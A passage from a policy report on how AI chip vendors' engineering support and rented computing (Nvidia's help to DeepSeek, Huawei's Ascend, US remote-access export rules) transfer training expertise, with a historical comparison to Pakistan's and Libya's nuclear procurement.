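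Early customers therefore bear much of the burden while the vendor learns, so a company with a choice would usually prefer to wait. Graylin and colleagues expect Moonshot and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, to move their main pretraining to Huawei's new system only after it has proved reliable, or if Nvidia's chips become too hard to get. The first users will more likely be Huawei's own Pangu team, telecoms companies and state-backed clouds.

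A government can speed this up by giving companies reasons to become early customers. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend, and American export rules have made American chips harder to buy. DeepSeek lost months on R2, but Huawei's engineers probably learned from the attempt. A state that wants a domestic chip industry may consider the delay worthwhile even if the customer doesn't.

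The value of φ depends on how openly customers share what they learn. Zyphra published much of its experience with AMD's platform, and the Shenzhen institute has described its changes for Ascend in detail. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may share more with Huawei than closed Western companies would, because many already publish their models and want China to have a strong chip industry. Competition between developers discourages sharing.

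Some of this experience will become less useful when the hardware changes. Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips at the end of 2026, more than 20 times as many as in CloudMatrix 384. Every chip in CloudMatrix can communicate with the others at full speed, but in the new system data between distant chips has to pass through several shared links, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours. Engineers who learned to train models on CloudMatrix will know a lot about Huawei's chips and software, but they will have to work out again how to divide a large model, and Huawei will be learning this at the same time as its first customers.

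## Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek

Nvidia has far more experience of AI training than AMD or Huawei, and in 2024 it shared some with DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026 that this support had "enabled" DeepSeek to achieve frontier AI capabilities. If he is right, a vendor's engineers can help a company nearly catch up with the leading AI companies. DeepSeek's own publications suggest that the support mattered less than he claimed, because the company already had years of experience and designed most of the methods that made its training cheap.

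### Moolenaar's evidence and his conclusion

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), writes that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He cites documents that the committee had requested from Nvidia about its dealings with DeepSeek. They cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, published in The Standard. Moolenaar also quotes an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for its full training. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market and sold it there until US export controls covered it in 2023.

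The quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's public *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where the first follows the word "our" and refers to DeepSeek's work. Someone at Nvidia probably copied them from there. Nvidia's staff may instead have seen a draft, which would suggest a closer relationship, but the phrases would still describe DeepSeek's results, not Nvidia's contribution. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) blurred this distinction by presenting the first phrase as Nvidia's explanation for the performance of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3.

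Moolenaar's statement that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek is believable, but his conclusion that their help enabled DeepSeek's success needs more support than he gives. He doesn't say how many engineers took part, how many hours they worked or what they did. He also doesn't compare training speed with and without their help.

Moolenaar calls the support "extensive", but he also writes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a commercial partner deserving "standard technical support". Both descriptions can be accurate if Nvidia gives every serious customer a lot of help. At the time, DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist and looked like an ordinary civilian research lab. Reports that the Chinese military was using its models came later.

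Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. It also criticised the US administration's critics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*. In the statement The Standard quotes, Nvidia did not dispute or describe the technical support. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Moolenaar wanted strict limits on sales of the newer H200 chip, which Nvidia wanted to sell.

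### What DeepSeek knew before V3

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that was training AI models long before either company was widely known. In 2021 High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips, using lessons from an earlier cluster. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes four years of designing, building and running Fire-Flyer 2.

The group departed from Nvidia's standard design by using the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, and by giving each eight-chip server one network card instead of nine. Its cluster needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for a similar cluster of Nvidia's DGX servers. An and colleagues report roughly 80% of the DGX's performance at half the cost.

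The engineers had to write more software to use the cheaper hardware. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between chips, was slow on these servers, so they wrote a replacement called HFReduce, which combines the chips' results on each server's ordinary processors. In tests, it moved 6.3–8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6–4.8 for NCCL. The group also built its own training framework, storage system and scheduler. It typically saved checkpoints every five minutes and tested every server weekly. Its engineers had already encountered chips that miscalculated without reporting an error, which made the loss jump or stopped a model from learning.

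DeepSeek therefore had experience in all five layers before it trained V3. It had been running a cluster for about two years when Reka and Imbue were struggling with their first clusters.

An and colleagues also describe asking engineers at AMD and Nvidia why NCCL was so slow. The cause turned out to be a missing feature in AMD's server processor. The vendors helped explain the problem but couldn't add the feature to processors already in use, though HFReduce avoided the problem.

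An and colleagues consulted vendor engineers, but their acknowledgements thank only colleagues at DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The V3 report also credits only DeepSeek's own team. Given the omission by An and colleagues, the lack of credit to Nvidia in the V3 report is weak evidence that Nvidia did nothing.

### Where V3's savings came from

Meta's Llama 3 run used more than 20 million chip-hours in 54 days, at least seven times as many as V3 needed in total, for a similar amount of training text. Most of the difference comes from the models' designs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and needs 2,448 billion operations, almost ten times as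 many.

DeepSeek's chips reached 39–44% of their theoretical speed for 16-bit numbers, depending on how one counts some operations, which is close to the 38–43% Meta reported for Llama 3. So better tuning, by DeepSeek or Nvidia, can't explain much of the gap between the two totals.

That speed was still difficult to reach with this kind of model, because moving tokens between chips would have taken about as long as the calculations. Training could have taken nearly twice as long if DeepSeek had done one after the other. The H800 made this harder because its links within a server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

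DeepSeek's main answer was a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds small batches of text into the model from both ends of the chain of chips that holds its layers, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts (small specialised sub-networks), and DeepSeek limited those eight to at most four servers. A token then crosses the slower network between servers only once for each server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right chips.

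Most of V3's multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the results. In a test with random numbers, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. Some existing software, including Nvidia's, used this limited precision by default. DeepSeek instead moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. It also scaled numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value wouldn't reduce the precision of all the others. In tests on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that in a 16-bit run.

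| Source of the saving | Effect | DeepSeek's part | Nvidia's possible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | About a tenth of the operations per token that Meta's model needs | Developed it through earlier models | Little |
| 8-bit training | Up to twice the speed for most multiplications | Designed the framework and scaling method | Hardware, published code, details of the chip's rounding |
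| DualPipe | Hides most of the communication time | Designed it | Advice on running two tasks on one chip |
| Routing and communication code | Less traffic on the slower network | Designed it | Advice on low-level instructions |
| Network layout | Two layers of switches instead of three | Designed it | Hardware, NCCL, advice on settings |

### Where Nvidia's help could have mattered

DeepSeek certainly used Nvidia's published work. The V3 report credits the technique of moving partial sums to more precise circuits to CUTLASS, Nvidia's free library for matrix multiplication. DeepSeek's network layout performed well partly because Nvidia's NCCL library can route data through the links inside a server. To answer users' requests faster, DeepSeek used an Nvidia technology that lets a chip instruct the network card directly. All of these were public, so DeepSeek could have learned about them without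 speaking to an Nvidia engineer.

Direct support would have been most valuable for things Nvidia hadn't published. Someone with access to the H800's design could say in minutes how the chip rounds a sum, while a customer has to work it out from experiments. DeepSeek described the 14-bit limit in December 2024, and five months later Zhao and colleagues described the chip's internal number format in more detail. They could have got those details from further tests or from Nvidia. DeepSeek also wrote parts of its communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia's chips, where advice from people who know the hardware can save a programmer much trial and error.

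Nvidia could also have helped with faulty equipment, but any help it gave left some problems unsolved. Zhao and colleagues still list network links that drop out and miscalculations that the chips don't detect, and they ask vendors for better diagnostic tools.

Nvidia probably had less influence on the decisions made during the run. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas the K2 team did so 40 times. Reliable hardware may have helped DeepSeek avoid this, but DeepSeek chose the data, the model's design and the training settings.

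### Why vendors give engineering help away

According to Moolenaar, Nvidia says the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its products. The flywheel is the idea that successful customers attract more developers to Nvidia's chips, whose software then makes the chips more useful to later buyers.

Nvidia can easily recover the cost of free support through extra chip sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a support engineer costs $400,000 a year and that Nvidia makes a profit of $20,000 on each chip. The engineer would cover that cost by bringing in 20 extra chip sales a year, about 1% of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

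Helping a customer train with fewer chips may not hurt Nvidia's sales. Investors worried that sales would suffer in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% because DeepSeek had matched its rivals with far fewer chips. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek's advances showed how useful its chips were for the Chinese market, and that meeting demand for DeepSeek's services would take more of them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. An efficient model can also be cheap enough to attract many more users, and serving them takes more chips.

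Nvidia gains experience as well. DeepSeek's engineers used the H800 in ways few others had tried, and their publications include long lists of requests to chip makers. The engineers ask for more precise sums, built-in scaling of small groups of numbers, and separate hardware to handle communication, because communication took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. Any vendor can read these lists, but engineers who had worked with DeepSeek would have learned about the problems earlier and in more detail. DeepSeek can't take credit for every later improvement, since Nvidia had already announced that its next-generation Blackwell chips would scale numbers in small groups.

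Moolenaar's letter contains more evidence of this exchange. Nvidia proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-use product for its business customers, and described using R1 to automatically write code for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has also released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between chips, which Nvidia's other customers can use. The share of customers' experience that reaches the vendor, φ in the formula for a vendor's learning curve, was probably high in this case.

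Support also makes a customer less likely to leave. The more DeepSeek adapted its methods to Nvidia's chips, the harder it became to switch, as its failed run on Huawei's chips suggests.

### Did Nvidia close a gap or polish expert work?

In Moolenaar's view, Nvidia gave DeepSeek help that it couldn't have managed without. The best argument for this is that V3 required skills that DeepSeek couldn't have learned on Fire-Flyer 2. The A100 doesn't support the 8-bit format that V3 used, and Fire-Flyer 2's servers had one network card instead of eight. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had trained a large open model with 8-bit numbers before. Experience with one generation of memory chip often helped little with the next, and the same may apply here. Nvidia knew the new hardware better than any customer did, and DeepSeek knew enough to make good use of a short answer, so a single explanation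 could have saved it weeks.

Nvidia may instead have made an already good system somewhat better. DeepSeek had spent years running about five times as many chips as it used for V3, and had replaced Nvidia's software where it was too slow. The learning curve used earlier shows why support is worth less to such a customer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20 runs' experience and Nvidia had 50. Even if half of Nvidia's experience transferred (θ = 0.5), DeepSeek's cost would fall by only 23%, whereas the newcomer in the original example saved 44% at θ = 0.1.

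If the support did save 23%, V3 would have needed about 3.6 million chip-hours without it. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumes, the extra chip-hours would have cost about $1.7 million. Pretraining would have taken about 70 days instead of 54, a delay too short to keep DeepSeek from reaching the frontier.

Nvidia could be said to have "enabled" the run if it had removed an obstacle that was stopping the run altogether. The most likely obstacle is 8-bit training, which failed in one of DeepSeek's experiments when DeepSeek scaled some of the numbers in larger blocks. But DeepSeek could probably have gone back to 16-bit numbers. Even if that had doubled the chip-hours, V3 would have used less than a third of the chip-hours Meta used in those 54 days.

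The public evidence therefore favours the second reading. Most of it comes from DeepSeek, which has an interest in taking the credit, and nobody outside the two companies has checked who first thought of each method. But DeepSeek's account is detailed and explains the savings well, and Moolenaar's best technical evidence also comes from DeepSeek's own statements.

### Records that could settle the question

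Nvidia's support records would be the most useful evidence, especially if they include the engineers' hours, DeepSeek's questions and Nvidia's answers. Someone could compare their dates with DeepSeek's history of code changes to see whether DualPipe or the 8-bit method existed before Nvidia got involved. Measurements of training speed before and after each fix would show how much Nvidia's help mattered. Gains of a few per cent each would support the second reading, while a run that couldn't continue until Nvidia supplied unpublished code or information would support Moolenaar's.

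Records for other large customers would show whether DeepSeek got special treatment. If the internal report that Moolenaar quotes predates DeepSeek's publication, Nvidia didn't simply copy a public document.

US lawmakers returned to Nvidia's dealings with China on 1 December 2026, when they questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He denied sharing secrets, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026). The next day they interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath. The House Select Committee on China released the full transcript of his interview on 7 December with *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). Teter may know what support Nvidia authorised and when, but the engineers who worked with DeepSeek would know much more about what that support achieved.

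## Rules on renting computers and expertise to foreign rivals

In his letter, Moolenaar doesn't accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping DeepSeek. US export controls mainly cover goods that cross borders, and a company can rent out a chip or answer an engineer's question without shipping anything. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences for chips in overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Engineering help for a civilian customer still seems to fall mostly outside the rules.

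### Why export law fits services badly

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to export certain goods, software and technology from the US, or to move them within or between foreign countries. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the definition of an export predates the modern internet and suits physical shipments.

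Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The chips crossed a border once, when a Malaysian data centre bought them. Since then, only data and commands have travelled between China and Malaysia.

The department considered cloud services in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. It decided that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of what a customer creates on its machines, so the provider doesn't need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see a customer's restricted data. It also decided that letting people use software online, without downloading it, isn't an export of software. Latham & Watkins credit this last opinion with helping the online software business grow quickly.

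The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Under the same reasoning, a data centre could still give customers remote access to chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Advice is harder to classify than rental. The regulations treat some unpublished information as "technology", even if one engineer passes it to another in conversation. Instructions for manufacturing a restricted chip would count. Advice on running one is less likely to count, and a suggestion to save checkpoints more often probably doesn't. The regulations define technology for "use" as covering operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and the department normally applies that definition only to information that covers all six.

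### Chinese companies that rented chips abroad

Chinese companies have been renting restricted chips for several years. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties.

Later cases were larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, owned by an Indonesian telecoms company and housed in Jakarta. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on slightly fewer chips, each less than half as fast. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology group Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka through the Japanese company Datasection.

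Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diverting the chips would have been illegal, but renting out chips in Malaysia generally was not. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and lawmakers questioned him the next month.

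The Jakarta and Osaka clusters were big enough for serious training runs, but a large cluster can also serve a finished model to users. It isn't clear how much engineering help came with the chips, so these cases are better evidence of rented computing than of rented experience.

### The rules before November 2026

Section 744.6 of the regulations is the only one of these rules that mainly covers help. It limits how US persons, including American companies and citizens, may support certain foreign activities, even if no American product is involved. These activities are mainly weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and advanced chip making in China. Support includes any contract or service that the person knows may assist them. The section is in force and would bar an American engineer without a licence from knowingly helping a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model.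 It generally doesn't apply to work for a civilian AI company.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered remote access, but mainly by requiring records and reports. The department does not appear to have finalized it.

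The department issued guidance in May 2025 on training AI models for companies headquartered in China. An exporter may need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knows the provider will use them to train such a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US persons who help with the training may need a licence too. The guidance therefore covered chips, rental and engineering help, but only for purposes that the regulations already restricted. No later rule seems to have withdrawn it.

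The H200 rule of January 2026, now in force, loosened the limits on chip sales to China. It covers chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications to ship them from the US to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to the House Select Committee on China, the rule forbids buyers from giving prohibited users, such as the military or security services, remote access to the chips. It contains little about engineering help.

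Companies headquartered in China still face a presumption of refusal if they want the chips outside China, according to the Federal Register (2026). A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owns in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's guide *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales are hard to police and give China chips it wouldn't otherwise have, helping it develop better models.

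The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and that access poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when the Associated Press reported on it in mid-November. If the bill becomes law, the department will still have to decide which items and customers need a licence. The bill covers remote access to any controlled item, including chips and software, but not advice.

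A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said American companies needed "legal clarity" to make such reports.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department issued a new rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to align remote access more closely with the controls on physical shipments.

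Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act had argued that the department had no power to license remote access. The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts such a rental after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point.

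The rule measures computing in total processing performance (TPP), which for one chip is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell chips. The department counts data centres together if they are linked and share work as a single system.

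The table applies this threshold to some of the clusters in this report, including ones that had no connection to China. The figures are approximate.

| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 384 A100s | 0.2 |
| Falcon-180B | Up to 4,096 A100s | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
| Datasection, Osaka | About 15,000 Blackwells | 45 |

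The threshold is low enough to cover most serious attempts to train a leading model, but it limits the size of a rented cluster, not how long a customer can use it. A customer who rented about 760 H800s for roughly five months could get the chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3 needed, but would learn less about large clusters. At one failure per 25,000 chip-hours, the smaller cluster would have a failure about every 33 hours, compared with every 12 hours for DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

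The department will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already had large rentals of this kind have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption could be hard to police, because chips used to run a recommendation system can later be used to train a language model.

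The rule also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. These checks partly serve the purpose of the January 2024 proposal but apply to a narrower group.

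The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule. A chip that an American cloud company buys and uses in the United States is never exported, so the rule doesn't seem to apply if a Chinese customer rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department close this gap.

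Data centre operators may challenge parts of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers several of the department's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals important but "contestable". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar praised the rule as an "important step".

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Chips | Remote access | Engineering help |
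|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.6 | In force | Not the main subject | Only as support for restricted activities | Yes, for restricted activities |
| Customer identification, January 2024 | Proposed, apparently never final | No | Identity checks and reports | No |
| Training guidance, May 2025 | Guidance on existing rules | Yes, for restricted purposes | Yes, for restricted purposes | Yes, for restricted purposes |
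| H200 rule, January 2026 | In force | Yes | Bars prohibited users | No general limit |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Through remote access | Yes | No |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Introduced | No | Voluntary reports | No |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Yes | Large rentals at overseas data centres | No general limit |

### Why a government might allow rental

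A government can monitor and control a rented cluster more easily than one that a company has already sold. Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider knows who pays for a cluster and how much computing power the customer uses. It can keep records, check some of what the customer says about its work and withdraw the service if the customer breaks the rules.

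A cloud provider can roughly estimate the size of a training run from usage records. If a customer uses 2,048 H800s for 54 days, that is about 2.65 million chip-hours. At 40% of each chip's maximum speed for 16-bit numbers, the cluster would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider probably doesn't know this percentage exactly, but a range of 20–50% gives an estimate of 1.9–4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is accurate enough to distinguish an attempt to train a leading model from a small experiment, provided the customer really is training a model.

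A cloud provider can also stop a job within minutes by ending the customer's access, whereas Nvidia can't easily take back a chip it has sold. Licences could make this power more useful by requiring providers to keep records or report sudden increases in use.

Limits on rental also have drawbacks for the US. *AI Export Controls*, from the pro-market think tank American Action Forum, says the Remote Access Security Act would probably make it harder for foreign adversaries to develop military technology and AI, but would probably also hold back AI development in the US. Cloud companies could lose customers and would have to spend more on checks, though the November rule reduces this problem by setting a threshold high enough to exempt most small customers.

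### What the provider can't see and the customer keeps

A provider that rents out bare machines sees little of what customers run on them. It can measure power use and network traffic, which may help it distinguish training from inference, but it can't tell from these what data a customer is using, what the model is for, or whether the customer wrote its training recipe or stole it. Many customers would refuse to let a cloud company inspect their code and data, since these are often their most valuable secrets.

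The more a supplier helps a customer, the more it usually sees of the customer's work. An engineer who diagnoses a hung job has to read its logs and perhaps some of its code. A customer of a training API sends the provider its data and every training command. The services that help a beginner most are therefore easier to supervise than machines rented without support, if providers are willing to check how customers use them and the law allows providers to report what they find.

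A provider that ends access also can't take back what the customer has already gained. Reflection's checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, so a customer with a 10-gigabit connection could download one in under two hours and continue training elsewhere. The customer's staff would also keep their experience, as the engineers who trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud did.

The main weakness of judging a rental only by the number of chips is that it ignores whether the chips come with managed help. Managed help is more useful for finishing the current model, but renting bare machines may teach the customer more about running its next cluster. A government that wants to limit a rival's long-term experience might therefore worry more about bare machines, even though they come with less help.

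### Does refusal build up foreign suppliers?

The American chip industry argues that customers who can't use its products will help foreign competitors improve. In May 2025 Huang called US export controls on AI chips a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 chip controls, described the US as betting that time was on its side while China and others tried to replace American technology faster.

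The argument is partly right. Vendors learn from their customers' training runs, so a Chinese developer that gives up a cluster in Osaka and moves to Huawei's chips helps Huawei fix its software. The November rule also makes Nvidia's chips harder to get, one of the conditions under which Graylin and colleagues expected Moonshot and Alibaba to switch to Huawei.

China was building up Huawei even while Chinese companies could still legally rent large Nvidia clusters abroad. In 2025, for example, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Access to rented Nvidia chips may have slowed the move to Huawei, but it didn't stop it. The rule is also less likely to drive customers to foreign cloud companies than one that applied only to American providers, because a Malaysian or Japanese provider needs a licence for the same chips. The main winners would therefore be suppliers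 of non-American chips.

If computing power matters most in the next two years, refusing large rentals could delay Chinese developers while Huawei is still catching up. If the competition lasts for decades, the experience Huawei gains from its new customers could matter more than that delay. The rule's case-by-case licences allow a compromise, but the department hasn't yet had time to show how it will use them.

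### Help that no rule clearly covers

The most obvious gap is free technical support for a civilian customer, such as the help Nvidia gave DeepSeek. Section 744.6 would have applied if Nvidia's staff had known they were supporting military intelligence or another restricted activity. Otherwise they probably wouldn't have needed a licence to explain why a communication routine was slow, as long as they didn't reveal controlled technology. Charging for the help wouldn't have changed this.

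The November rule covers software and technology associated with the restricted chips, so some technical documents may need a licence, but it doesn't appear to limit engineering advice in general. An engineer could still help a Chinese company with a cluster it obtained legally. However, the regulations forbid anyone from servicing a chip they know was exported illegally.

In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to clarify the limits on who may use H200s and to consider restrictions on Chinese AI models in the US. He didn't ask it to require licenses for technical support, which is surprising given how much importance he attached to Nvidia's help.

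The regulations generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely obtain, which includes published experience such as Imbue's scripts or Nvidia's open-source libraries. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the trained parameters of certain advanced models, which was part of a 2025 rule that the government never enforced.

The department could require a licence for direct engineering help to the same companies, above the same threshold of 12 million TPP. The rule would be fairly easy to define, since suppliers already have to identify those customers and measure their clusters. It would restrict private advice on loss spikes and the sharing of unpublished details of a chip. But it would have to distinguish advice from ordinary bug fixes, and vendors would lose some of what they learn from expert customers. It also couldn't stop a rival from installing a publicly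 released fix, such as HPE's network fix for Alps.

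## What bought help adds to a stolen design: Pakistan, Libya and AI training

A rival that steals a training recipe still has to carry it out, and may try to buy the experience it lacks. There seems to be no public case of this in AI, but two states did something similar with nuclear technology. Pakistan and Libya both used designs that originally came from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, and both bought equipment and advice abroad. Pakistan reportedly had a bomb by 1984, while Libya tried for about two decades and never came close to building one.

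### What Pakistan had besides the plans

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco. Security was relaxed at the plant in Almelo, which housed Urenco's centrifuges for enriching uranium. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, colleagues repeatedly saw him walking through the building with a notebook and did not find it suspicious.

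Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes the plans Khan took as incomplete, inaccurate and based on a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's, which meant reworking its whole enrichment programme. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete. Countries that developed simpler machines by themselves took two years on average.

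The comparison may understate how much the stolen plans helped, because some of those countries, such as Italy and Sweden, had much stronger industries than Pakistan. But it suggests that a stolen design can be harder to use than a simpler one a country develops itself.

Pakistan also had trained staff of its own and foreign suppliers, and China gave it weapon designs, weapons-grade uranium and technical help on site, according to The Dispatch (2021). Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks the Chinese designs and uranium did little to speed Pakistan up, since its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. That is open to doubt, because Pakistan reportedly received the designs and uranium in 1982, only two years before it succeeded, and advisers on site may have made the documents much more useful.

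### What Libya got for its money

Khan later sold nuclear technology through a network of companies and middlemen, mainly to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya skipped very little of the slow work in a weapons programme, although the US State Department described the network in 2009 as "one stop shopping" that let countries leapfrog it, as The Dispatch reports. The table below follows *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which investigated Libya's programme after the country renounced it in December 2003.

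| Date | What Libya bought or could have bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s to 1992 | Help from a foreign centrifuge expert | No working centrifuge |
| 1984 | Khan's first offer of centrifuge technology | Libya declined because it lacked the staff |
| 1986 | A modular plant for processing uranium, from a Japanese company | Partly assembled, never operated |
| 1991 | Designs and some parts from Khan's network | Libya thought them poor value, and a UN embargo interrupted the deal |
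| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | One machine passed a test by October 2000; no group of machines was complete by April 2002 |
| 2000–02 | An order for 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type | Deliveries lacked essential parts |
| 2001–02 | Documents on weapon design | No sign that anyone worked on a weapon |

Even with assembled machines, Libya needed more than three years to test one successfully. The foreign expert, who is the closest parallel to a vendor's engineer working beside a customer's staff, helped for about ten years without producing a working centrifuge. For Libya, the transfer coefficient θ was close to zero. Montgomery quotes Khan's explanation that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how.

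Libya's suppliers also served it badly. Much of the equipment from the 1991 deal stayed in storage in Dubai, and the network's suppliers were spread over 13 countries, which must have made quality hard to control. Libya gave up only a year after parts for the newer machines began arriving in bulk, so it might have achieved more with more time. Some of this history also depends on Libya's own statements, which at first left out about a decade of contact with Khan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The IAEA often concluded only that Libya's account was "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it can't fully confirm something.

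A company that rents a cluster can complain, withhold payment or change supplier, but a secret buyer of nuclear equipment has few such options. Dennis suggests that Khan might have sold slightly defective equipment to buyers who couldn't tell. Libya therefore needed its own expertise even to check whether it had got what it paid for.

North Korea did better than Libya. Montgomery reports that it chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's uranium technology didn't speed up its first bomb. Iran realised it had bought a poor design but couldn't test a machine based on a new one until 2009.

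### The dispute over tacit knowledge

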